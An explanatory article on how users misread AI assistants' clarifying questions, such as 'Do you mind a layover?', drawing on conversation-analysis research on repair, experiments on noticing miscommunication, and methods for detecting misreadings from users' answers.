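# Detecting that a user has misunderstood an AI's question

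## What it means to misread an AI's question

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often ask a question to learn what the user wants before they answer a request or act on it. Researchers call this a clarifying question. Sometimes the user misreads the question, taking it to ask something other than what the assistant meant, and answers that instead. The assistant then receives an answer that looks like any other and acts on it.

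Suppose a travel assistant asks, "Do you mind a layover?" The user skims the question, reads it as "Is a layover all right?" and answers "Yes", meaning that a layover is fine. But as an answer to the actual question, "Yes" means that the user objects to one. The assistant therefore removes every flight with a stop and offers only the nonstop flights, regardless of price. It has interpreted the answer correctly for the question it asked, and the user has little reason to suspect a misunderstanding because the list doesn't show that any flights were removed. Travellers who do object to layovers also answer "Yes", so the assistant can't tell from the word alone whether the user misread the question. It has to estimate how probable each case is.

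Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is That Clear?* that assistants increasingly ask such questions. For example, ChatGPT may ask a user to confirm their goals before it starts a long research task (OpenAI, *Deep research in ChatGPT*). Its shopping feature asks about the buyer's budget, who the item is for and which features matter (OpenAI, *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT*, 2025). Anthropic gives developers a tool that lets its model Claude ask one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options, and Claude pauses its work until the user responds. Claude normally receives the text of each question with either the label of the option the user picked, which doesn't show how the user read the question, or the user's own words if the developer allows free text.

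Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in half a million sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Claude stopped its own work, the most common reason (35% of stops) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval before acting. These shares are approximate because Claude classified the stops itself. They also don't measure how many of Claude's questions the users understood.

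### What counts as a misreading

The linguist Humphreys-Jones (1986), in *An Investigation of the Types and Structure of Misunderstandings*, kept a diary of one hundred misunderstandings between native speakers of English. She defines a misunderstanding as a case where the hearer believes the speaker expressed something different from what the speaker intended to express.

That definition would count even trivial differences. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, adds a threshold. Write M for the meaning the speaker intended, M̂ for the meaning the listener reconstructed, and d for the distance between the two. There is a misunderstanding when

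d(M, M̂) ≥ τ,

where τ is the point at which the difference would lead the listener to another action, commitment or conclusion. For a question, this comes down to whether the correct reading would have drawn a different answer. A user who thinks that every layover involves a change of planes has a slightly wrong idea of the question. If that user would accept a stop of either sort, the answer is the same and nothing has gone wrong that matters.

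Misunderstanding differs from non-understanding, which *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings* (Hirst, McRoy and colleagues, 1994) defines as a failure to find one complete interpretation, either because the hearer finds none or because the hearer finds several and cannot choose. The hearer knows that this has happened, so a user who does not know the word "layover" can ask what it means. In a misunderstanding, the hearer has an interpretation and believes it is complete and correct, so they have no reason to ask. Any method that waits for the user to report confusion will therefore catch non-understandings but miss misunderstandings.

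A user can understand a question and still answer it badly, for example because they hold a false belief about the world. McRoy and Hirst call this a misconception in *The Repair of Speech Act Misunderstandings by Abductive Inference* (1995), and their example is believing that Canada is one of the United States. A traveller who says "Yes, I mind" because they wrongly think nonstop flights cost no more has understood the question. They need a fact about prices, and rewording the question would not help. The distinction is less clear when the false belief is about a word in the question. Someone who thinks "layover" always means a night in an airport hotel has a misconception about English that makes them misread the question.

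Careless and joking answers fall outside the definition. A user who taps the first button to get rid of the prompt hasn't interpreted the question at all. One who replies "only if there's a bar" has probably understood the question and is joking. Skimming is close to carelessness, but the skimmer in the layover example did interpret the question and answered honestly based on that interpretation.

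Sometimes the user understands the question but the system records the wrong answer. A speech recogniser may turn "nah" into "yeah". Text input can fail in a similar way. In a sample program that Anthropic provides for permission prompts, any input other than "y" counts as a refusal, so a user who typed "sure" to approve an action would block it.

A change of mind is the hardest of these for an observer to distinguish from a misreading. Suppose an AI asks two travellers whether they mind layovers, and both answer "Yes". One does mind, but sees the prices and decides that a stop is bearable. The other misread the question and now wants to know why the cheap flights are missing. Both end up asking for flights with a stop, but only the first traveller's answer was true when given. Changes of mind are common enough to matter. In Anthropic's data, 5% of people's interruptions of Claude Code were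 to change the requirements partway through a task.

### Grounding and the question-answer pair

People in conversation work to establish that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose, which linguists call grounding. Two people arranging to meet at a station, for example, need to agree on which station but can leave much else vague. A nod, an "okay" or a relevant reply can establish this understanding.

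Clarifying questions are part of grounding. Zheng and colleagues describe how asking a question, getting an answer and acknowledging it gives both sides evidence that they have reached common ground, a stock of things they both know and know that they share. Abbaschian points out that the same process can seem to confirm a shared understanding when the two sides understand different things, since apparent acceptance may hide a misunderstanding and people readily take silence for agreement. The layover exchange outwardly looks like successful grounding because the assistant asked, the user answered, and the assistant acted on the answer.

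A question creates an expectation about the next turn. Conversation analysts, who study the detailed structure of talk, call a question and its answer an adjacency pair. McRoy and Hirst explain that the hearer need not answer, but must be ready to justify not answering. The speaker can therefore use the next turn to check understanding, taking a reply that is coherent as an answer as a sign that the hearer understood. If the reply is not coherent as an answer, the speaker has grounds to suspect trouble. In both cases the reply indicates how the hearer took the question, which McRoy and Hirst call the displayed interpretation.

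Answers vary widely in how much they reveal about how the user understood the question. If the travel assistant asks "When do you want to fly?" and the user writes "Gatwick", the user has clearly answered a question about where, and the assistant can correct the misunderstanding in its next turn, which is called third-position repair. "Yes" in reply to "Do you mind a layover?" reveals almost nothing, because it fits the question the assistant asked and the one the user had in mind equally well.

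### Kinds of misreading

A user can misread a question by taking a word to refer to the wrong thing. Hirst and colleagues reproduce a recorded conversation in which one speaker asks about "that weird creature over there". The other asks whether it is the one in the corner, gets a sound of agreement, and answers that it is just a fern plant. The first speaker had meant the television aerial to the left of the fern. The clarifying question didn't reveal the misunderstanding, evidently because "in the corner" fitted both objects. An assistant that asks "Should I delete the old version?" risks the same kind of misunderstanding when the folder holds two old versions.

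A user can also have the right thing in mind but draw its boundary differently from the assistant. For example, an assistant asks how many people are travelling, and a couple with a baby answer "two" because the baby will sit on a lap. This is especially likely with words of degree. Abbaschian gives the example of "soon", where the speaker has a threshold in mind but does not state it. Such answers are hard to detect because they tend to be plausible, as "two" is here, since many couples travel without a baby.

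A listener can also misread the purpose of a question. McRoy and Hirst discuss a family exchange in which a mother asks, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" Russ thinks she is about to tell him some news and replies, "Who?" She says that she doesn't know. Russ realizes only then that she was asking him, and he tells her who will probably be there. With an assistant, the serious mistake is confusing a request for permission with a request for an opinion. If the assistant asks, "Shall I go with the 9:40?", the user may think they are still discussing options while the assistant is waiting for permission to pay.

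Users can also misread a question by missing a negative. In "Do you mind a layover?", "mind" means "object to", so the question contains a negative that is easy to miss because there is no "not" to mark it. A user who misses the negative in a yes-or-no question tells the assistant the opposite of what they want.

Finally, a user may read every word of a question correctly and still be wrong about what an option will do. For example, Anthropic lists "approve and remember" among the ways an application can respond to Claude's permission requests. This option saves a rule so that matching actions skip the prompt next time. A user who chooses it while thinking only of the file in front of them believes they have allowed one deletion, when they have allowed a class of deletions. This is a misreading of the question as well as a false belief about the software, because an option's effect is part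 of what Claude is asking. The user answered "May I do this?" when the question was "May I do this, and things like it, without asking again?"

### How a misreading arises, grows and escapes notice

Abbaschian's taxonomy draws on nine fields, from information theory to intercultural communication, and reduces their accounts of misunderstanding to eleven mechanisms in a three-stage process. Eight mainly create a divergence between the intended and understood meanings, two mainly amplify an existing divergence, and one mainly governs whether anyone detects and repairs it.

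The first stage is a matter of inference. Abbaschian models the listener as someone who weighs candidate meanings m against the signal Y that reached them. With the terms for context left out, the rule is

p(m | Y) ∝ p(Y | m) × p(m).

The first factor on the right is how well the signal fits a candidate meaning, and the second is how likely the listener thought that meaning was beforehand. Suppose the skimming traveller noticed little more than "layover" and a question mark. Both readings fit that fragment about equally well, so the interpretation depends on what the traveller already expected, and someone used to being offered things will expect "Is this all right?" The model also explains why a user's confidence is poor evidence that they understood the question, because a listener can be nearly certain of the wrong meaning.

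A misreading can do damage on its own, but other factors can make it worse. The medium may strip out tone and other cues that would have helped. People also tend to explain confusion by the other party's motives. The traveller who sees only expensive flights may decide that the assistant is pushing costly fares, and is then less likely to reread the question.

Abbaschian defines a misunderstanding as undetected when neither participant recognises the divergence. It can also be detected but unresolved, or detected and resolved. The definition of a misunderstanding deliberately leaves out detection, since otherwise a misunderstanding would stop being one as soon as somebody noticed it. The formal version has two separate thresholds. τ determines whether a material divergence exists, and γ is how probable a divergence must look, given everything observable so far, before a detector reports one.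 In the layover exchange, the divergence is far past τ, but a lone "Yes" gives a detector almost no evidence with which to reach γ. A large divergence may produce obvious nonsense or, as with the flights, leave the conversation looking entirely ordinary, so its size doesn't indicate how easy it is to detect.

So far, the scheme is useful mainly as a vocabulary. Abbaschian has not fitted the model to data, leaves the distance d unspecified, and illustrates the mechanisms with nine cases, six of them constructed or stylised and all coded by one person. The scheme also doesn't exactly fit misread questions. It has separate mechanisms for wrong referents and misread acts, but a missed negation has to go under ambiguous wording, and a misjudged option has no obvious place. Abbaschian acknowledges a deeper problem with the evidence, which is that researchers usually learn of a misunderstanding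 because someone later corrected it. Humphreys-Jones found that participants detected and resolved most of the misunderstandings in her corpus, but a diary can include only the cases that somebody noticed.

### The assumption that users understand

Research on dialogue systems has mostly studied how systems misunderstand users, rather than how users misunderstand systems. Höhn (2017), in *A data-driven model of explanations for a chatbot*, observes that the dominant assumption in the field is that human users understand everything an agent may say. The field's vocabulary reflects this assumption. In the work Höhn reviews, "non-understanding" and "misunderstanding" both refer to failures by the system. In a non-understanding, the system cannot match the user's input to any representation, and in a misunderstanding, it matches the input to the wrong one.

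Exceptions include Höhn's own chatbot for people learning German and a study of museum visitors who had trouble understanding a robot guide. Höhn's chatbot detects when a learner signals that something is unclear, for example by typing a row of question marks or asking whether a word means what they think it means, and then explains it. This depends on the learner suspecting a problem, which the traveller who typed "Yes" did not.

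The assumption persists in recent work on clarifying questions. Much of this work trains or tests systems with simulated users, which are programs, usually language models, that play the user. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) and *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) instruct their simulated users to answer the question or say that they do not know, but never to misread it.

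## How people notice that their question was misread

People misread one another's questions too, and the person who asked often notices as soon as they hear the answer. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) explains how, using recordings of phone calls, therapy sessions, radio programmes and workplaces.

He starts with the displayed interpretation. Someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine" has treated the words as a complete question about their state that calls for a short answer rather than a long story. They reveal this interpretation by answering, without setting out to report it.

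### Correcting the listener after the answer

Suppose A asks B a question that seems clear to both of them. B answers without asking what A meant, and the answer shows A how B understood the question. If A meant something else, A can say so in the next turn, and B can answer again. This is called third-position repair because the correction comes third, after the question and the answer.

One of Schegloff's examples comes from a civil defence headquarters. Annie, the press officer, needs information for the media and asks the chief engineer, Zebrach, "Which ones are closed, and which ones are open?" Zebrach says "Most of them" and points, saying "This, this, this, this." Annie tells him she means the roads, not the shelters. Zebrach says "Oh!" After eight seconds he checks that she wants to know about the closed ones, then lists them, starting with Broadway.

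Zebrach's first answer was a coherent reply to Annie's words, because "ones" could refer to shelters or to roads. So Annie could not have caught the misreading just by checking that the answer was of the right type. She needed the details, and presumably the pointing told her which things he had in mind. Zebrach had no doubts the first time, and he checked what Annie wanted only after he found out that he was wrong.

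Schegloff found that these corrections have up to four parts, nearly always in the same order. The speaker opens with a word, usually "no", to signal that the conversation is about to stop for a correction. The speaker may then say something accepting, such as "that's okay", but almost only when the listener has mistaken the first turn for a complaint and apologised or made an excuse. Next, the speaker rejects the wrong reading, for example with "I don't mean the shelters" when the listener has the wrong thing in mind, or "I'm not criticizing" when the listener has mistaken the purpose. Finally, the speaker gives the right reading, typically after "I mean".

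Annie used only the rejection and the repair proper, but a teenager who called a radio programme used all four parts. He had said that suburban kids don't usually rob to get the object, and much later the host brought up a kid who robs a store. The caller said "No", agreed with the host's point, ruled out people who commit major crimes, and explained that he meant school vandalism such as broken windows. He began the repair proper too early, broke off after "I mean", put in the rejection and started again. Schegloff takes such restarts as evidence that speakers work to keep the parts in order. The repair proper has to come last because it presents the original turn again, and the listener can then respond to it straight away.

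Speakers have several ways of recasting what they said. The examples below are all Schegloff's, with the spelling regularised.

| Way of recasting | Original words | Recast version |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | "Which ones are closed, and which ones are open?" | The roads, not the shelters |
| Rewording | "What are you afraid of?" | "What kind of fear is it?" |
| Specific examples | "What is the weather out in that area now?" | Is it raining, or windy? |
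| Explanation | "Oh boy" (the host took it for excitement) | The caller had been listening to the commercial and was confused |
| Clearer repetition | "Did you get your thing today?" | The same words, spoken more distinctly |

During a hurricane, the director of civil defence asked Zebrach about the weather. Zebrach answered with wind directions, gusts of 60 to 65 miles an hour and an expected duration, but the director wanted to hear something like "It's raining." Zebrach had understood the subject of the question but not the kind of answer the director wanted. Speakers in Schegloff's recordings rarely just repeat their words more clearly. Most change the wording or add something, which makes sense if the original words were just misread.

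To make any of these corrections, the asker has to recognize from the answer that the question was misread, and how. Schegloff finds that people usually can, because the ways a listener may misunderstand a speaker are regularly connected to what the speaker means. But sometimes the answer just seems strange. A fire dispatcher asked a caller for the house number and heard "No phone." The dispatcher at first said only "Sir?", and the caller repeated that there was no phone at all. The dispatcher then said "No, I mean the house number", and the caller gave it as 3801.

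In another call to a radio programme, a man with a suspended licence mentioned that he worked in a driving school. The host evidently assumed that he was an instructor and asked what he did at the school. The man didn't see why the host was asking, so he couldn't correct the assumption. He said "Excuse me?" and then asked what the host meant. Several turns passed before he explained that he wasn't an instructor yet.

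### Why the opportunity does not last

The correction after the answer is the asker's last regular opportunity to catch a misreading. Before that, the asker can notice an ambiguity while still speaking and clarify it, or the listener can query the question before answering. According to Schegloff, people deal with the vast majority of problems of understanding in these two ways, almost immediately. A misreading gets past these checks when the question seems clear to both people.

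If the asker also misses the misreading, the listener may still discover it from what the asker does next. Schegloff calls this fourth-position repair and has only a handful of examples. In one, a visiting researcher named Marty asks the receptionist, Loes, whether she has a calendar. She says yes and reaches for the one on her desk. When he asks for one that hangs on the wall, she realises he wants a calendar to keep and says, "Oh, you want one." Russ also discovered his mistake this way. When his mother said "I don't know", he realised she had been asking who would be at the meeting.

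A traveller who has misread "Do you mind a layover?" has a chance to notice the mistake when the assistant shows the flights. If the assistant says "I've removed every flight with a stop", the traveller might say "Oh". A plain list of nonstop flights makes the mistake much harder to notice.

After that, the conversation moves on. A later turn might still reveal the misreading, but if nobody returns to the subject, it goes uncorrected. A person can correct a misreading whenever a reply reveals it, however much time has passed, which is why the teenager on the radio could correct the host long after his original remark.

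Schegloff uses a radio call from the late 1960s to show what can happen then. The host and a caller had been discussing both Korea and Vietnam, and they lost track of which country "there" referred to. The caller said that American troops were there under United Nations doctrine, meaning Korea. The host thought he meant Vietnam and asked where he had got "that cockeyed idea". By the end they were almost shouting. Each thought the other was ill-informed or bad-tempered, and neither suspected a misunderstanding. The host told the caller to check his facts and call again. When the caller rang back with the 1968 *World Almanac*, they discovered the mistake and the host apologised. Without the second call, each would presumably have kept thinking the other was wrong.

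Ekberg (2012), in *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space*, describes a similar disagreement between a home-care coordinator and her client over which care worker had visited last. They were talking about different services, which the client realised only when the coordinator was already thanking him and closing the call. He said he had thought she was talking about the grocery service, but he didn't go back and give a new answer. Ekberg considers such late discoveries extremely rare compared with ordinary repairs.

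An asker may also notice a misreading and let it pass. In one phone call Schegloff analysed, Betty asks her sister Ann whether Ann's husband, Bud, went golfing. Ann thinks the question is about herself and complains that she isn't allowed to. Betty sympathises and then asks about Bud as if for the first time. This is polite, but it means a lack of correction does not prove that the listener understood.

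Some settings seem to discourage correction. Schegloff cites research by Button that found no third-position repair in job interviews, and warns that his account may not hold where turn-taking follows special rules. An assistant that presents a set of options and then starts work may resemble an interviewer more than a friend on the phone.

### How often people start repairs

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, counted 2,053 repairs in 48.5 hours of informal conversation, or about one every 1.4 minutes. The conversations were in 12 languages from eight language families, including Argentine Sign Language. Listeners in all 12 used the same three basic methods. They signalled a problem without saying what it was ("Huh?"), asked about one part of what they had heard ("Who?"), or offered their own interpretation for confirmation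 ("She had a boy?").

This count covers only listeners who knew or suspected they had a problem, so it mostly measures non-understanding and trouble with hearing. It leaves out cases where an asker corrects a confident misreading. The third method can expose a misreading, because a listener who offers the wrong interpretation gives the speaker something to correct, but only a listener with some doubt will use it. The high rate shows that people repair conversations constantly, though it doesn't show what share of misreadings they catch.

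### How reliable people are as detectors

Recordings, like Humphreys-Jones's diary, can miss the misreadings that nobody noticed. Experimenters can get around this by creating the trouble themselves.

In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) had pairs of students chat by instant message for 15 minutes. Both members of a pair saw the same cartoon of five famous people, but with different colours, and had to find the differences. Meanwhile, another pair discussed a different cartoon. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software swapped partners between the two conversations without telling anyone, so messages about one cartoon reached people who were looking at the other. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that this had happened to half of them and offered $3 for correctly guessing whether it had happened in their own chat.

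Only 11 of 19 participants said that their conversation had been crossed. In a second study, where pairs discussed which of the famous people they would like to spend a day with, 10 of 15 did. The researchers had left out six people whose guesses contradicted everything else they reported. Between 27% and 42% failed to notice, depending on the study and how strictly the researchers selected clear cases. The researchers had described a similar situation to 20 students and professors, who all expected the other person to notice.

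The samples were small, and even these detection rates may be too high. When the researchers ran the same tasks without any swaps, 6 of 20 people still said that their conversation had been crossed, so some of the people who seemed to detect a swap were probably guessing. Still, the crossed transcripts usually contained signs of the swap. Four judges who knew about the swaps read the transcripts and misclassified only one of the 20 crossed ones from the first study and four of the 20 from the second. The participants were busy with a task and had no reason to look for problems, which is also normal for someone who has asked a question and is waiting to continue.

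Yeshiva University describes a later experiment in which 30 people talked with a confederate of the researchers face to face rather than by text. Eight minutes into the conversation, the confederate said "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and people often failed to notice that also.

These experiments tested whether people notice messages that make no sense in context. A misread question usually produces an answer that makes some sense, so the misreading should be harder to notice. *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (Keysar and Henly, 2002) came closer to this case by testing whether speakers can tell that a listener has taken the wrong meaning from an ambiguous sentence.

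In one study, forty speakers each read 16 ambiguous sentences to a partner, trying to convey one meaning of each. In "Angela killed the man with the gun", for example, Angela or the man could have the gun. After each sentence, the speaker turned away to avoid seeing the listener's face and judged whether the listener had understood. The *Chicago Maroon*, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, reports that speakers thought they had been understood 72% of the time, but listeners understood only 61% of the sentences. Listeners were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

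The newspaper adds that when speakers thought they had been understood, they were wrong 46% of the time. This doesn't fit the other figures. They do fit if 46% is instead the share of misunderstood sentences that speakers believed had got through. According to the university's own account, speakers wrongly suspected failure in 12% of cases. If that means 12% of the sentences that listeners understood, the total share of apparent successes is

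0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.88 ≈ 0.72,

which matches. On this reading, the speakers missed nearly half of the misunderstandings, even though they knew in advance that every sentence was ambiguous.

Keysar and Henly also played the recordings to 37 people who knew the intended meanings but hadn't taken part in the conversation. These overhearers estimated that listeners understood 56% of the time, when the true figure was 61%. Knowing the intended meaning therefore doesn't fully explain the speakers' overconfidence. The researchers suggest that speakers are occupied with the effort of speaking and give too much weight to the pauses and stresses they used to make themselves clear. The overhearers' average was more accurate than the speakers', but it doesn't show whether they could tell which sentences had been misunderstood.

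In a larger experiment, *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau and colleagues (2022) found a bigger gap between how often people were understood and how often they thought they were. They asked 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers to convey meanings by voice alone, using 12 phrases that each had four possible meanings. "What have you been up to?", for instance, could express friendly interest or a suspicion of infidelity. Listeners chose the right meaning 44% of the time, but speakers estimated 70% and listeners 85%. In 61% of cases both people believed they had succeeded, and in about half of those they were wrong. Speakers' confidence was only weakly related to whether the listener had understood (average correlation 0.23).

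When a listener is overconfident, the asker loses a warning they might otherwise get. Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, found that partial understanding increases this overconfidence. Italians overestimated their grasp of a speaker's intention more when listening to Spanish than to a Chinese dialect, even though they had a written translation in both cases. Someone who recognizes a few words in a question may likewise feel no need to ask about the rest.

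None of the experiments with ambiguous phrases allowed a reply, so they measure how well people judge understanding before they hear an answer. In conversation, the answer helps people judge this, but it can also mislead them. Lau and colleagues tell the true story of Mr Y. Bassok, whose travel agent asked for his first initial and last name. He said "Y", which she took as "Why?", and she explained that she needed his name for the reservation. He saw the mistake, told her that Y was his initial, and spelled out his surname letter by letter. The ticket she sent was made out to Y. Bass, evidently because she heard the last two letters as "OK".

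People are better at noticing misunderstandings when the task makes accuracy matter. In *Are People Sensitive to Problems in Communication?*, Micklos, Walker and Fay had 44 pairs take turns describing abstract shapes for the other to identify. The people identifying the shapes were less confident on the trials that failed, and repairs were also more common on those trials. So people can detect misunderstanding to some extent, but the crossed chats suggest that they can't be relied on to do so when nothing prompts them to look.

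### When the other party is a machine

A user who talks to an assistant may do even less of this work. In *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, Corti and Gillespie (2016) had people converse with a chatbot called Cleverbot. Some read its replies on a screen, while others sat with a person who spoke the chatbot's words aloud. The researchers told some participants in advance that the words would come from a machine and left the others to assume they were talking to a human. People were less likely to start a repair when they read the replies on a screen or when they knew a machine had produced them.

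Both conditions apply to most conversations with AI assistants. If the result carries over, users will be slower to ask about an odd question and slower to speak up when the assistant's next step shows that something went wrong, so the assistant will have to catch more misunderstandings itself. The effect may be weaker today, because users have more reason to expect an assistant to act on a correction than people talking to Cleverbot did.

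### What the answer has to contain

Like Annie, an assistant can work out which question the answer fits and compare it with the question it asked. McRoy and Hirst built a computer model of this process. But the method depends on how much information the answer contains. If Annie had asked, "Are most of them closed?" and Zebrach, thinking of the shelters, had said "Yes," she would have told the press that most of the roads were closed.

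Schegloff observes in *Third Turn Repair* that when people correct a misreading, they are almost always responding to more than a "yeah" or an "mm hm". When speakers correct themselves after such brief replies, they are usually fixing their own wording. For example, Jim asks Bonnie, "Is it going to be at your house?", and after she says "Yeah", he changes "house" to "apartment", though nothing in her reply prompted him to. Someone who says "yeah" may still have misread the question, but the speaker has nothing to notice, so the recording will contain no correction.

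Many clarifying questions invite this kind of reply, or just a click on an option. But if a traveller answers the layover question with "Yes, I'd love a few hours in Lisbon", the assistant can see that the traveller took the question for an offer, and can correct the misreading before it removes any flights.

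## Finding the misreading in what the answer says

McRoy and Hirst built their computer model in the 1990s, using hand-written rules about which replies to expect. Language models can now do something similar without such rules.

### Explaining a reply that doesn't fit

McRoy and Hirst describe conversation in terms of speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as asking for a fact or making a request. People can use the same words to perform different acts. Someone who says "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" may be asking for names or leading up to some news. Each act creates an expectation about the reply.

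| Speech act | Expected reply |
|---|---|
| Asking for a fact | The fact |
| Asking a yes-or-no question | Yes or no |
| Making a request | Doing what the speaker requested |
| Leading up to some news | A question asking for the news |
| Testing what the hearer knows | An answer that shows what they know |

Each act also expresses attitudes. Someone who asks for a fact, for example, expresses that they don't know it and want the hearer to tell them. The program records these attitudes so it can detect when a later turn contradicts them.

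When a reply arrives, the program works through these steps:

1. It tries to explain the reply as a sensible next move, such as the expected answer, a challenge to the question or the start of a new exchange.
2. If that fails, it looks for another act that its own words could have performed.
3. It checks whether the reply would have been expected after that other act.
4. If so, it infers that the hearer mistook one act for the other, and it can then say which one it meant.

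Logicians call this abduction, or reasoning from an observation to the assumptions that would explain it. If T is what the program knows about conversation and G is the reply, the program looks for a set of assumptions A such that

T ∪ A ⊨ G, and T ∪ A is consistent.

In words, the assumptions and the background knowledge must together imply the reply without contradicting each other. The program can assume "the hearer misunderstood me", but does so only when it can find no coherent interpretation of the reply. McRoy and Hirst believe people do the same. This restriction also keeps the search manageable, since allowing for misunderstandings greatly increases the number of interpretations to consider.

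One example is a recorded conversation in which a speaker asks, "Where do you do this?" and hears, "To make the crops grow." The reply gives a purpose instead of a place. It would be a normal answer to "Why do you do this?", which sounds similar, so the hearer probably took "where" for "why". The speaker then says, "I said where do you do it," and learns that it happens in a tin hut in Greeba.

The program could not have solved this case because it handles only mistakes about which speech act the speaker performed, and "where" and "why" questions are both requests for a fact. A detector for AI assistants would also need to compare the content of the possible questions. Otherwise it would miss the misunderstanding when a user answers "When do you want to fly?" with "Gatwick".

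McRoy and Hirst ran the program on a conversation about a dinner, with one copy playing each speaker. A asks, "When is the dinner for Alfred?" because she wants to know. B thinks she already knows and is testing him, so he guesses, "Is it at seven-thirty?" A believes that B knows the time and is aware that she doesn't, so she has no reason to expect a question back. Her copy of the program finds that her question could also have been a test, and that a tentative guess is a normal reply to a test. It infers the misreading and produces "No, I'm asking you." B's copy then reinterprets the question and answers, "Oh, I don't know."

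In these runs, whenever the program proposed which act a speaker was performing with an utterance, a person confirmed the act. The runs therefore show that the reasoning works once the program has the right reading, but not that it would find that reading by itself in an ordinary conversation.

The preference for coherent interpretations also makes the program miss some misreadings. McRoy and Hirst give the example of interpreting Russ's "Who?" from his mother's side. The program can treat "Who?" as a new question, which is coherent, so it does not have to assume that Russ misread his mother's question.

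### Expectations in a telephone service

DIALOGOS, an Italian telephone service for train times, used expectations in a similar way in the 1990s. Danieli's *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* describes how the system recovered when it misheard a caller, which is the reverse of a caller misunderstanding the system.

One caller asked to go to Roma, but the system recognized this as "Arona" and replied, "To Arona. What is your point of departure?" Besides a plain yes or no, it expected any of seven kinds of reply, including a departure city, a denial that the caller was going to Arona and a new destination. The caller said they were going to Roma. This didn't answer the question about departure, so the system treated it as a correction, went back to the earlier turn and asked, "Are you going to Roma?" It didn't need to recognize the word "no"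 to do this, which was useful because Italian callers often corrected it simply by repeating themselves more loudly.

The system could miss an error if the caller's next reply was of the kind it expected. Another caller wanted to leave from Pisa at eight ("alle otto" in Italian), but the system recognized this as "Aeroporto", the airport station. It repeated the wrong station and asked where the caller was going. The caller answered "To Firenze", which was the kind of reply the system expected, so the mistake remained until the system asked about the whole route.

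In a field trial, 500 people who had never used such a service called the system from all over Italy. Callers got the train times they needed in 84% of the 923 calls evaluated. Danieli had no version without expectations for comparison, so the figure doesn't show how much the expectations helped.

### Comparing readings with a language model

A language model can write out several ways a user might read its question and judge which one the answer fits best, without needing a list of speech acts and expected replies. Suppose a travel assistant asks, "Shall I go with the 9:40?" and the user replies, "Probably. What else leaves that morning?" The assistant meant "May I buy the 9:40 ticket now?", but the user may have understood "Do you think the 9:40 is the best choice?" The reply could follow either question, but it's much more natural after the second, so the assistant should hold off on buying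 the ticket.

The comparison can be written as a ratio. Let r₀ be the reading the assistant intended, r₁ another plausible reading and a the user's answer. Then

L = p(a | r₁) / p(a | r₀),

where p(a | r) is the probability that someone who read the question as r would give that answer. If L is far above 1, the answer points to a misreading, and if it's close to 1, the answer doesn't help. A system also needs to know how common misreadings are before it can decide what to do about a high ratio.

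Unlike McRoy and Hirst's procedure, the model compares the readings even when the answer makes sense. It could therefore catch Russ's misreading, since "Who?" is an odd reply to a real request for names but the obvious reply to someone who is about to share news. However, comparing every answer with several wrong readings creates more opportunities for false alarms.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) includes a prompt for a related task. A model receives an ambiguous request, a list of possible interpretations, a clarifying question and the user's answer. The model has to choose the interpretation that matches the answer, or write a new one if none does. The list covers what the request might have meant, but not what the user might have thought the clarifying question meant. If the user misread the question, their answer can still match an interpretation, and the model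 would then treat it as their preference. If the answer matches nothing, the model has to write a new interpretation to fit it, even though the mismatch may come from a misreading. To detect misreadings, the list would also need to include possible readings of the clarifying question.

A model can also fail to generate the interpretation that the user intended. In the same study, the model that simulated the user and the model that generated answers sometimes settled on the same interpretation and missed valid alternatives. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) argues that some valid interpretations of an ambiguous question are not accessible to a given model, because they depend on the model's knowledge. The paper tests for access by having the model propose an answer, rewrite the question so that only this answer fits, and then answer the rewritten question. If the model reliably gives the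 same answer again, it probably has access to that interpretation.

Something similar might work on a user's answer. A model could read "Gatwick" without the original question, write the question it seems to answer, and compare the two questions. This would avoid listing every misreading in advance, but it could only work for answers that suggest a particular question.

### Evidence from real conversations

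*Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could find misunderstandings in meetings between people who spoke different languages and relied on automatic speech translation. Two annotators read English translations of 14 two-person meetings, most of which they both covered, and marked 222 misunderstandings in total. They attributed about 30% to causes that could also have arisen in a single language, such as mentioning something unfamiliar to the other person, and the rest to translation errors, delays and technical faults. In 43% of cases, the speakers showed no sign of noticing soon afterwards.

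The researchers then asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to find the misunderstandings. Their prompt suggested looking for places where someone had to ask whether the other person understood, or where the two speakers' topics didn't match. The annotators accepted 122 of Gemini's findings and rejected 36, and they counted 137 misunderstandings that it had missed. From these counts,

precision = 122 / (122 + 36) ≈ 77%, and recall = 122 / (122 + 137) ≈ 47%.

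The paper swaps the two percentages, but the counts show that Gemini missed more than half of the misunderstandings and was usually right when it reported one.

Both percentages are rough. Gemini often reported a single misunderstanding in a long passage where the annotators had marked several, which lowered its measured recall. The annotators also disagreed about which of its findings were wrong. In each of five meetings, one annotator rejected four findings and the other rejected none. Newer models would probably do better, but an assistant would have a harder task. Gemini could read the whole meeting, including any later turns that revealed the misunderstanding, whereas an assistant has to decide what to do as soon as the user answers. Like Gemini, the annotators worked from the text, so they would have missed any misunderstanding that left no trace in it.

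Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, studied more than 84,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT and Gemini about money or health. They trained a classifier to find messages in which users said they didn't understand the AI's response, such as "I don't get your answer". The odds of such a message were about 2.6 times as high when people were trying to learn about finance, after allowing for other measured factors. When people wanted a simple financial fact, the odds were about a quarter lower. In the finance conversations, even responses that scored as easy to read were associated with more of these messages as they got longer.

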